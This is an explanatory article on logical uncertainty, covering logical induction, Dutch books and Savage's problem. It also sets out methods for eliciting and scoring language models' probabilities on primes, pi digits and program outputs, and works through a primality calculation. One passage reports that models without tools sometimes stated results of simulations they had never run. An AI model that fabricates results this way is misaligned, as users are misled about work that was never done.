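# Testing language models' probabilities for primes, digits and program outputs

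## What logical uncertainty is, and why primes, digits and programs test it

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that logic or arithmetic already settles but that the reasoner has not worked out. A standard example is whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. The digit is fixed, and a laptop can compute it in seconds, but most people who had to answer on the spot would put the chance of a 7 at about one in ten. A reasoner can be uncertain in the same way about whether a large number is prime or what a computer program will print.

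Philosophers and statisticians have discussed such cases since at least 1950. Researchers can now also use them to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models produce probabilities as part of their normal operation, and researchers can compare them with the probabilities that a bounded reasoner, one with limited computation for each question, ought to have.

### The gap in probability theory

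*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates logical from ordinary uncertainty with the example of a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. An observer who knows the program but not the input, which perhaps came from a coin toss, is uncertain about an empirical fact and can't settle it by thinking. If the observer instead knows that the computer calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, they may still not know the output, but they could work it out by thought alone.

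Probability theory can represent doubt about the coin but not about the digit, because one of its basic rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". B must then be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If B is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives B probability 0. A reasoner's credence in a statement is the probability they give it, and a credence of 10% in B breaks the rules whether B is true or false. To follow the rules, a reasoner must be certain of every logical truth, a condition that philosophers call logical omniscience.

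Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains the result in terms of models, the mathematical structures in which a given set of axioms holds. Credences that obey the rules amount to a probability distribution over these structures. The rules therefore allow doubt only about statements that are true in some structures and false in others, which are the statements the axioms neither prove nor refute. Each digit of pi is the same in every structure, so the rules allow no doubt about it.

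The classic defence of the rules has the same problem. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person whose credences break the rules will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone is willing to buy or sell, at 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit buys the ticket if the digit is a 7, for a profit of 90 cents, and otherwise sells it and keeps the 10 cents. The bettor is certain to lose, but because the bookmaker knows a piece of arithmetic that the bettor doesn't, not because the bettor reasoned badly. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, conclude that requiring people to avoid all such losses is implausibly strong, since only a logically omniscient bettor could do it.

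### From Good and Savage to limited resources

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of the rules for limited reasoners. He later used the name "dynamic probability" for a credence that can change through thinking alone. In chess, for example, the rules already determine which side, if either, can force a win from a given position, but a player has to judge the position after looking at a tiny part of what could follow.

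Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of personal probability, described a problem with it in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). Under the theory, a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi has to compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether the attempt would end in paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking, replying the same year, stressed that the difficulty is entirely general. He proposed relaxing the rule about implication so that it binds a reasoner only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B.

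This permits a credence of 10% but gives no reason to prefer it to 90%, because almost any credence is allowed before there is a proof. Savage's paper is also an early source for the idea that a reasoner who knows nothing relevant to a claim should give it a credence equal to the base rate, the rate at which similar claims are true. This partly solves the problem. For "this digit of pi is a 7", the base rate is about 10%.

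The difficulty is deciding what counts as "similar". A large number ending in 5 resembles other numbers of its length, some of which are prime, but it also resembles other large numbers ending in 5, none of which is prime. A reasoner with time to check the last digit should use the narrower group. The right base rate thus depends on which patterns a reasoner can check within the budget. Haim Gaifman, who in 1964 had worked out what full coherence means for credences in logical sentences, turned to reasoning under limited resources in 2004. He assigned probabilities to statements of arithmetic and required coherence only within a restricted set of sentences.

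### Logical induction

The most developed theory of these credences is logical induction, by Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The theory still uses a bookmaker but limits what the bookmaker can do.

The reasoner's credences serve as prices in a market. If its credence in a statement is 50% on day n, then on that day anyone can buy a share in the statement from the reasoner, or sell one to it, for 50 cents. The share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process produces proofs. For example, by day n it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

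A trader is a program that takes the day and the history of prices and outputs orders to buy and sell. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it needs to produce the strategy for day n grows at most polynomially in n (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ). Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, no price could be right for a sentence such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents", because a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents, sell at every other price, and profit every time.

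Each day, a trader's cash and shares have a value under every assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far do not rule out. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed floor and have no upper bound. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader never has more than $50 at risk. By day 1,000, its thousand shares are worth $1,000 and have cost $500, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day. A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

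A reasoner can meet the criterion without knowing every individual fact. A trader with the 87,653rd digit of pi written into its program can make some money from knowing the digit, but only a finite amount. A trader can make unlimited profit only if an error keeps recurring in a form that an efficient program can find.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any such proof process. Their algorithm lists all efficiently computable traders, gives each a budget and merges them, with shrinking weights, into one trading firm. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm's orders would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever the truth turns out to be. Such prices always exist because of the continuity condition. The firm's total gain then stays below one dollar, and since the firm would exploit the market if any single trader could, no trader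 can. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a limited reasoner. They designed the criterion to secure two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow from it.

One of the two consequences that matter most for primes, digits and programs is that a logical inductor learns computable patterns early. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of provable statements, the inductor's credence in the nth statement on day n tends to 1, however hard each statement is to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n may take until long after day n, but after enough cases the inductor becomes nearly certain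 by day n that the output will be 0, 1 or 2. If its price for that prediction stayed low, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the run to finish and collect the difference.

The other consequence concerns statements with no usable pattern. Suppose that a fraction p of the statements in a sequence are true, and that no efficient method, even one that consults the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence with a different fraction. Then the inductor's credence in the nth statement on day n tends to p. For "this late digit of pi is a 7" the value is 10%, provided that no efficient way of predicting the digits exists. (Yuan noted that people hold this credence even though, in 2016, nobody had proved that each digit occurs a tenth of the time in pi.)

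A program can compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so a logical inductor asked about that digit on day n must learn the digit itself, and a credence stuck at 10% would be a mistake. For this reason, Garrabrant and colleagues use positions that grow according to the Ackermann function, which soon puts the digits beyond any practical computation. Whether 10% is the right credence depends on both the digit's position and the computation available. For Savage's bettor, who has a few seconds and no computer, 10% is reasonable at a much earlier digit.

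Both results hold only in the limit. The credence comes within any chosen distance of the right value after some day N, but the theorem puts no bound on N. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that no computable function can give, for every provable statement, a day by which an inductor's credence must have come close to 1. Changing a market's prices on any finite number of days also doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. Two logical inductors can therefore price the same claim about the 87,653rd digit of pi at 10 cents and 99 cents on day 1,000, and both still meet the criterion. The theory doesn't determine a correct credence for one question on one day, and its inventors call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

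Getting such a number, here called the target, requires adding something to the theory. The natural method is to set a limit on computation, find the patterns that can be computed within it, and take the base rate among the questions that those patterns don't distinguish. For a large number N that has not been tested for divisibility, this gives a probability of being prime of about 1/ln(N), as Yuan mentions. The method goes beyond what the theorems establish, but it agrees with what a logical inductor would learn over a long enough run of similar questions.

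### Why these questions make good tests

Mathematicians usually meet logical uncertainty in conjectures, which make poor tests. Garrabrant and colleagues opened their 2016 paper with the evidence for the Riemann hypothesis. Such a conjecture can stay open for generations, and even once it is settled, a single result shows very little about whether a credence of 90% was too high.

A computer can check in a fraction of a second whether a 20-digit number is prime. There are 9 × 10¹⁹ such numbers, nearly all of which have never appeared in any text, so an experimenter can keep drawing new ones. This matters because a language model may have memorised the answer to a well-known question, such as the first digits of pi. The experimenter can also vary the difficulty in small steps by adding digits to the number, moving further along pi or lengthening the program, and can allow the model more or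 less working before it answers.

Fresh questions help only if their answers are separate facts, because a thousand questions that all depend on one fact are in effect one question. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of statements in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the statements in each group are all true or all false depending on whether one remote digit of pi is even. A credence of 50% is right for each statement. Yet after a large group turns out true, most of the statements given 50% so far are true, and if the next group turns out false, most are false. The reasoner looks badly calibrated because its stated probabilities don't match the frequencies, even though it hasn't made a mistake.

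The three kinds of question test different skills. Remote digits of pi have no pattern a model could notice, so it only has to keep its probability for each digit near 10%. Primes have many patterns that are easy to check, starting with the last digit, and each one changes the probability the model should give. A program's text often lets a reader narrow down the output without tracing the run. For example, a program that ends by doubling a whole number will print an even one. In all three, an experimenter can also change a surface cue, a feature of how the question is written that has no bearing on the truth, and see whether the model's credence changes.

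### Language models as reasoners with a budget

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, come from training on text. It receives text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. For example, it might receive 87653 as 876 followed by 53. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has a hundred thousand entries or more. A token with score z gets a probability of eᶻ divided by the sum of these exponentials over the whole vocabulary. A program then selects a token, usually by drawing at random from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

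During training, an algorithm adjusts a language model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. When the model cannot compute that token, the best it can do is match how often each candidate occurs in similar passages. These frequencies may be poor base rates for primality, because people who write about whether a large number is prime have seldom picked the number at random. Primes may be far more common in such passages than among the whole numbers, so a model could match its training text very well and still overestimate the probability that a randomly chosen number is prime.

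The limit on computation is unusually clear in a language model. The common design, the transformer, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. This takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter in use, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text. A harder question gets no extra computation unless it is also longer, so a model that answers directly, without written steps or tools, does a nearly fixed amount of computation.

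A model with a hundred billion parameters does about two hundred billion operations per token, while a standard primality test on a 20-digit number needs at most a few thousand multiplications. A target based only on these counts would require every model to be certain of the answer. That target is unsuitable because the test's multiplications must be done in sequence, a network has perhaps a hundred sequential layers, and training may never have produced the right procedure. It is more useful to define the budget by naming procedures that a reasoner could plausibly complete, such as checking the last digit or dividing by the first few primes, and to work out a target for each.

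Traced reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, relaxes the limit on how much it can compute. Each extra token adds another pass through the layers, and the model can refer back to the steps it has written, so it can do a long division one line at a time. Many current models do this by default, sometimes in a trace hidden from the user, so an experimenter who wants direct answers has to prevent it. Tools remove the limit almost entirely, because a model that can run code can write a short primality test and read the result.

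The kind of model also matters. A base model is trained only to predict text, so its probabilities estimate how a document would continue. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests, often with rewards for responses that people or other models rate highly. Its probabilities describe what it is likely to reply, which may not match how likely the reply is to be true. Given the question about the 87,653rd digit of pi, a base model may continue with a second quiz question, while an instruction-tuned model may name a digit, explain how to compute one or decline to guess.

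## Getting a probability out of a language model and scoring it

To find a model's credence that 87,653 is prime (it is 23 × 37 × 103), an experimenter can read the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens "Yes" and "No", ask it for a percentage, ask it many times and count how often it answers "Yes", or offer it bets. These methods often give different numbers for the same model and question, so a reported credence means little without the method used to get it.

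### Four ways to elicit a credence

The token method uses the scores that a model computes anyway. The experimenter writes "Is 87,653 prime? Answer Yes or No." and reads the probability of each candidate for the next token. Some of the probability usually falls on other wordings. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.42, "yes" 0.06, "No" 0.28 and "no" 0.04, while the remaining 0.20 goes to tokens such as "It" and "Probably". Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, compare three rules for such cases. Taking "Yes" alone gives 42% and arbitrarily ignores "yes". Adding up the affirmative tokens gives 48%, but "No" and its variants then get 32%, and the two don't sum to 1. Normalising solves that problem by dividing by the total for both answers:

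credence = P(affirmative) / (P(affirmative) + P(negative)) = 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32) = 60%

Keeling and Street object that even this rule discards words such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the claim. They see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of the word "Yes" with a 12% probability of the word "probably".

An experimenter can at least record how much probability the rule keeps. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, took the 100 most likely tokens, added up the probabilities of those that matched "yes" or "no" (ignoring spaces and capitals), and recorded the total before dividing by it. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the median total was 0.968. A low total suggests the model was about to write something else.

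A high total doesn't guarantee a valid reading. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes faults that went undetected in a test of small models despite a minimum total. In one, a Cyrillic letter that labelled an answer was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the results. In another, the template that wraps questions for a reasoning model used up the first answer token. Because of such faults, the method should be tried on easy numbers, such as 10 and 11, before hard ones.

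Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that users often can't see token scores. The experimenter can then ask the model for a percentage. The reply is randomly sampled and can vary, so a careful experimenter asks more than once. Stated percentages also cluster on a few values. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.8-27B's 960 stated probabilities took only eight distinct values, and 70% of them were either 0.05 or 0.95. A model that answers 5% for anything unlikely can't give the correct probability that a random 20-digit number is prime, which is about 2%.

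Counting answers over repeated samples is another way to estimate a probability when the model's scores are hidden. If the model answers at once with a single token, the share of "Yes" answers approaches that token's probability, but slowly. At a share of 50%, a hundred samples leave a standard error of 5 percentage points, and reducing it to half a point takes 10,000. The share also depends on the sampling settings. The program that draws tokens first divides their scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves a 60–40 split between "Yes" and "No" unchanged, 0.5 turns it into 69–31, and a value near 0 produces "Yes" almost every time. Some programs also drop the least likely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no tokens dropped. If the model writes out its working first, the share instead measures how often its attempts at the calculation end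 in "Yes".

In the betting method, the experimenter offers the model a ticket that pays $1 if 87,653 is prime, first at 5 cents, then at 10 cents and so on. A model that maximises expected winnings stops buying when the price in dollars exceeds its credence. A cautious model stops earlier, so the price at which it stops depends on both its credence and its attitude to risk. A better design offers a choice between this ticket and a lottery ticket that pays the same prize with a known probability, which the experimenter varies. Caution affects both options equally, so the probability at which the model switches from one ticket to the other is its credence.

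Models can also misinterpret betting odds. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models for fair odds on their own answers to questions about causes. GPT-4o offered even odds 55% of the time, and 81% of the time with a shorter prompt. Even odds imply a 50% chance of being right, yet GPT-4o kept 96% of its answers when asked to reconsider. Pawitan and Holmes suspect that it misunderstood the odds.

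### Holding the computation fixed

To compare any of these numbers with a target, an experimenter has to know how much computation went into it. For a direct answer, the experimenter switches off tools, including any code interpreter that the service runs by default, and either switches off reasoning or sets its token allowance to zero. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, set the allowance to zero when they asked models to predict their success at single-step programming tasks. Otherwise, a model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before predicting whether it would succeed.

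The experimenter should then check the output. A limit of one or two tokens leaves no room for written steps. If the answer is a percentage, the reply should contain nothing else. The number of tokens billed should also match the visible text, since that number often includes hidden reasoning. Instructing the model to be brief isn't enough. Pawitan and Holmes did this with every question, but the models didn't always comply, so they still had to inspect all the outputs by hand.

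The budget can change the result greatly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models all the figures needed to calculate which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to. Without reasoning, all five models' probabilities soon strayed far from the correct ones. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact values. In a harder version that required simulation, models without tools sometimes reported the results of simulations they had never run, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with a code interpreter wrote a working simulation and came close to the right probabilities. A model could also make up the result of a primality test, so a trace that mentions running one needs checking.

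### Scoring the answers

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what turned out true. The Brier score is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better for both. Suppose three forecasters judge the same four numbers, one of which is prime:

| Credence in "prime" for the prime | For each composite | Mean log loss | Mean Brier score |
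|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0.562 | 0.188 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.168 | 0.030 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.159 | 0.245 |

The forecaster in the top row has a log loss of −ln 0.25 = 1.386 on the prime and −ln 0.75 = 0.288 on each composite, for an average of 0.562 across all the numbers. Its Brier scores are 0.75² = 0.5625 on the prime and 0.25² = 0.0625 on each composite.

Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real credence. If the real credence is q and the stated one is p, the expected Brier score is

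q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. The share of correct yes-or-no answers has no such property. Forecasters who say 25% and 1% both call all four numbers composite and are right three times out of four.

The same calculation, with the target in place of q, gives an average penalty for a wrong credence of (p − q)² under the Brier score and q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) under log loss. The two scores can rank credences differently when true cases are rare. If the target is 2%, the Brier penalty is 0.0009 for a credence of 5% and only 0.0004 for one of 0.01%. The log loss penalty is 0.012 for the 5% credence and 0.086 for the 0.01% credence, which is too low by a factor of 200. Log loss is therefore more informative for large primes, but a single credence of 0% in a true statement makes its average infinite. Experimenters usually replace zeros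 with a small floor (Filbry and colleagues used one in a million for a related measure), and the choice of floor can then largely determine the result.

Neither score separates calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell true cases from false ones. The forecaster who says 25% every time is perfectly calibrated, since a quarter of the numbers are prime, but doesn't distinguish the prime from the others. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case received a higher credence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the forecaster who always says 25% and 1 for the forecaster who gives the one prime 70% and the other three numbers 10%. The second forecaster is less well calibrated on these four numbers, because the number given 70% was prime and none of those given 10% were. Always giving the base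 rate is enough for remote digits of pi, but not for primes.

### Checks that need no answer key

A Dutch book is not evidence of bad reasoning if it depends on arithmetic the reasoner doesn't know, but some Dutch books require no arithmetic. Every whole number above 1 is either prime or composite, so the credences in "prime" and "composite" should sum to 1. The credences in the ten possible values of a digit should also sum to 1, and rewording a question should not change the credence. A bounded reasoner can meet these requirements without computing anything about the number. To test the sums, the experimenter has to ask about each possibility in a separate question, because normalising the probabilities of the "Yes" and "No" tokens for a single question, or of the ten digit tokens, makes them sum to 1 automatically.

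Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a trader can guarantee per unit staked. Suppose a model gives "prime" 30% and "composite" 60%. A trader who buys half of a $1 ticket on each pays 45 cents and is certain to receive 50 cents, a profit of $0.05 per dollar staked. The profit also equals the smallest shift that would make the credences coherent, here to 35% and 65%. If the model gives each of the ten digits 12%, the sum is too high by 0.20, but the profit is only 0.02 because the stake is spread over ten tickets.

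Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about a stock's next-day return, for 100 pairs of stock and date. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, each in a fresh session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

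In the same experiment, irrelevant remarks acted as surface cues and made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent. These included notes from the user such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a mention of a phone battery at 70%. Some remarks raised incoherence about tenfold, and the largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one that gave the user's gut feeling as 70%. Asking about all 14 events in one query reduced incoherence almost to zero.

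Filbry and colleagues found a similar contrast with questions about future events. They built 30 scenarios to test whether probabilities summed to 1, whether broader events got at least as much probability as narrower ones, and whether equivalent questions got the same answer. When each question went to a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones consistent with them, so tests of credences about primes should use a new session to ask for the probability that a number is composite. Otherwise the model can subtract its previous answer from 100.

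Li and colleagues compared Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities with the probabilities it stated, with reasoning switched off. They took 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, and asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. This made 480 pairs of questions, and the two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1. The sums differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 for token probabilities and 0.122 for stated ones. With the token method, the model answered "No" to both questions in 196 pairs. Token probabilities usually summed to less than 1, while stated ones summed to slightly more on average. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from how the probabilities are elicited. For Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, the difference was 0.064.

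Dragonevskiy suggests why rewording a claim might change the probability that even a perfect predictor of text gives it. Suppose texts in one style affirm a claim 60% of the time and texts in another style affirm it 40% of the time. The best predictor would match each style's rate, so a trader could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents in one style and sell it for 60 cents in the other. More training data wouldn't remove the gap. In tests of four small models, Dragonevskiy posed the same claims as yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. The average profit was 0.15 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.064 for one with 7 billion.

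A coherent model can still be inaccurate. A model that always gives "prime" 100% and "composite" 0% passes the coherence test on every number. Within a single format, Dragonevskiy's 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent, largely because nearly all its credences were close to 0 or 1. When Dragonevskiy trained a small model with a penalty for incoherence, half of the runs became coherent at the expense of accuracy, in some cases by moving every credence to 50%. With the Brier score on known facts added to the training objective, this did not happen in eight of ten runs.

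### Trained confidence, overconfidence and bets

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) was the first work to train a model to state its confidence on arithmetic. It introduced CalibratedMath, a set of elementary mathematics problems of many types, and trained GPT-3 to give both an answer and a confidence such as "90%". The model's stated confidence became reasonably well calibrated and stayed moderately so when the type of question changed. The problems that were hard for GPT-3 differed from those that are hard for people, so it couldn't succeed by copying human expressions of doubt. Lin and colleagues found that neither GPT-3's own token probabilities nor cues such as the size of the integers accounted for the result, which suggests that its stated confidence depended on more than the surface features of the question.

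Models without such training tend to overstate their confidence. Pawitan and Holmes asked models whether 250 arguments were logically valid. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave a confidence of 100 to every answer, though only 62% and 66% of their answers were right. Barkan and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,140 Python tasks, and every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most still tended to give higher estimates to the tasks they later solved than to those they failed.

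Barkan and colleagues then offered the models contracts that paid $1 for solving a task and cost $1 for failing. Each model saw nine contracts in a row and had an even chance of being able to solve each task. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated estimates, but those estimates were too high, so offering money did not correct the overconfidence. As it experienced failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half of the contracts, while its stated estimates fell much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion. An experimenter who inferred the model's probabilities from its choices alone would have mistaken its growing caution for a large drop in confidence.

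Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether six others would correctly answer 100 mathematics and logic questions, including some on primality. In one condition the predictors only made predictions, and in the other they also staked an imaginary currency at even odds. Predictions were right 81.5% of the time with stakes and 79.1% without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.089). Accuracy differed more with the size of the stake. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, while 168 of the 170 with stakes of 40,000 or more were right.

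The experiment's design may explain part of that pattern. The models received feedback after every 25 questions, and with stakes their accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over four rounds. Their average holdings grew from 1 million to 6.7 million coins over the same period, so they could place larger bets just as their predictions improved. Todasco also didn't ask for percentages, so the experiment can't show whether stakes reveal more than a direct question would.

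### Whether these numbers are credences

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers say a model has a 60% credence, they generally mean it literally. Many researchers want models to report their confidence honestly, which makes sense only if the model has a real degree of confidence to report. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. Small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity can predict better than chance whether a statement is true. This shows that the activity carries information about truth, but not that the model believes anything, let alone to a particular degree. Even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them, because the results depend on sampling settings and on the wording of the question.

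Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that token probabilities are not beliefs about the world. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues a report of a toss should give "heads" a probability that matches how often people write it in such reports. A model that has to predict the toss should say "heads" every time, because this gives the highest accuracy. The correct answer is 60% only when the model is asked for the probability itself. On this view, it is a category error to call a model badly calibrated because its token probabilities exceed its share of correct answers, since the two were never meant to match.

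Wagner and Abend therefore recommend asking for explicit probabilities, though they accept that current models often state them badly. Keeling and Street don't regard such a statement as direct evidence of a credence, because a random draw determines which number appears. They are concerned with whether the number describes a state of the model, while Wagner and Abend want a correct probability for the event. An experimenter can measure how far a stated percentage is from the target without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

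Wagner and Abend's argument also applies to primes. If the target probability that a number is prime is 5%, an instruction-tuned model that maximizes accuracy should give "Yes" a token probability near 0, even if it would state 5% when asked for a percentage. If an instruction-tuned model gives "Yes" 40%, maximizing accuracy can't be the reason, because that would lower the probability. In a base model, 40% might reflect the training text.

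## Working out the right probability that a number is prime

A target probability such as that 5% combines the base rate, which is the share of primes among numbers of the same size, with the results of whatever checks the reasoner has time to make. The calculation below works out the probability that 999,985,999,949 is prime, given increasing amounts of time for checks.

### The base rate and the first few divisions

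The base rate comes from the prime number theorem, which Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896. According to the theorem, there are roughly x/ln(x) primes up to x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) explains that Li(x), the integral of 1/ln(t) from 2 to x, is a more accurate estimate. Li(x) grows by about 1/ln(x) when x increases by 1, so the share of primes among numbers close to N is about 1/ln(N). Near 10¹², the logarithm is 27.63, so about 3.6% of numbers are prime, or one in 28. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, so the share depends slightly on the exact range. Among all twelve-digit numbers, it is 3.72%.

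In *Prime number heuristics*, Torsten Ekedahl (2005) labelled treating 1/ln(n) as the probability that n is prime "Heuristic (=crazy)", since n either is prime or isn't. A reasoner with limited computation can sensibly use 1/ln(n) as a starting credence, but only before looking at the digits of n. Harald Cramér built a model in which each number is prime with probability 1/ln(n), independently of its neighbours. *Primes in short intervals* (2020) points out that this model wrongly implies there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, although one number in each pair is even. It corrects the model by accounting for small primes first, as does *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026).

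Suppose a reasoner has checked that a small prime p does not divide N. One whole number in p is a multiple of p, and none of these multiples is prime except p itself. All the other primes therefore lie in the remaining fraction, 1 − 1/p, of the numbers. The share of primes within that fraction is higher by a factor of

1 / (1 − 1/p) = p / (p − 1).

The last digit of 999,985,999,949 rules out both 2 and 5, which raises the target from 3.6% to 3.6% × 2 × 5/4 = 9.0%. The digits add up to 98, which is not a multiple of 3, so the target rises by a factor of 3/2 to 13.6%. Dividing by 7, 11 or 13 also leaves a remainder, so the factors 7/6, 11/10 and 13/12 bring the target to 18.9%. If any of these divisions had left no remainder, the target would have dropped to 0.

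The same figures give the best average log loss that a reasoner can expect from each set of divisibility checks. Over random numbers near 10¹², always answering 50% gives an average of 0.693, and always answering 3.6% gives 0.156. Using the last digit lowers the average to 0.121, and checking divisibility by all six primes up to 13 lowers it to 0.093. A model that averages well below 0.093 over many random draws must have used more than these six primes, whatever it writes about its method.

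### Dividing by more primes

Multiplying the factors one by one becomes tedious for a long list of primes. A theorem of Franz Mertens, which *A note on the Cramér-Granville model* (2025) uses, gives the product of all the factors up to a limit z as approximately e^γ ln(z), where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and e^γ is about 1.781. The target after ruling out every prime up to z is then

e^γ ln(z) / ln(N).

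For the example with z = 100, this gives 29.7%, close to the 30.1% from multiplying all 25 factors. With z = 13, it gives 16.5% instead of 18.9%, so the full product is better for short lists.

At the other end, when every prime factor up to √N has been ruled out, the shortcut fails. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so N is then certainly prime. But ln(√N) is half of ln(N), so the formula gives a probability of 1.781/2 = 0.89 for every N. *Rhymes in primes* (2022) finds the same error when counting primes. Removing the multiples of every prime up to √x should leave only primes. The product has the right dependence on ln(x) but predicts 12% too many of them.

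The error arises because the product treats divisibility by different primes as independent. For small primes this is almost exact: in any run of 30,030 consecutive numbers, exactly 5,760 have no factor among 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. It is wrong for large primes, since a number below 10¹² can't have three prime factors above 10,000. Once z passes 10,000, the numbers that remain are either primes or products of two primes larger than z. Counting those products gives about ln(u − 1) of them for every prime, where u = ln(N)/ln(z), and so the target becomes

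1 / (1 + ln(u − 1)).

At z = 100,000 this gives 74.8%, and the shortcut gives 74.2%. At z = 500,000 the figures are 90.9% and 84.6%. At z = √N, u is 2 and the target is exactly 1. *On Goldbach's Conjecture* therefore restricts the p/(p − 1) correction to small z. For larger u, the exact correction involves Buchstab's function. This function quickly approaches the constant behind Mertens' formula, so the shortcut works well until z gets close to √N. A question in the University of Cambridge's exam *Paper 124* quotes a bound that shows how quickly the function approaches this constant.

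The number 999,985,999,949 equals 999,983 × 1,000,003. A reasoner who tries the primes in order finds no factor among the first 78,497 and grows steadily more confident that the number is prime. The next prime, 999,983, is the last one below the square root, and it divides the number. Each of the reasoner's earlier probabilities was still right given the divisions done by then, because most numbers with no factor found by that point are prime.

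### Tests that don't look for factors

A reasoner can settle the question much sooner with a test based on a theorem of Pierre de Fermat. If n is prime and b is a whole number from 1 to n − 1, then bⁿ⁻¹ has residue 1 when divided by n. Any other residue proves that n is composite without revealing a factor. Repeated squaring keeps the work small. For 999,985,999,949 and b = 2, the calculation takes 39 squarings and some doublings, with a division by n after each step to keep the numbers short. The residue is not 1, so the target drops to 0. (The factors offer a quick confirmation: on division by 999,983 the power leaves 48,593, but it would have to leave 1.)

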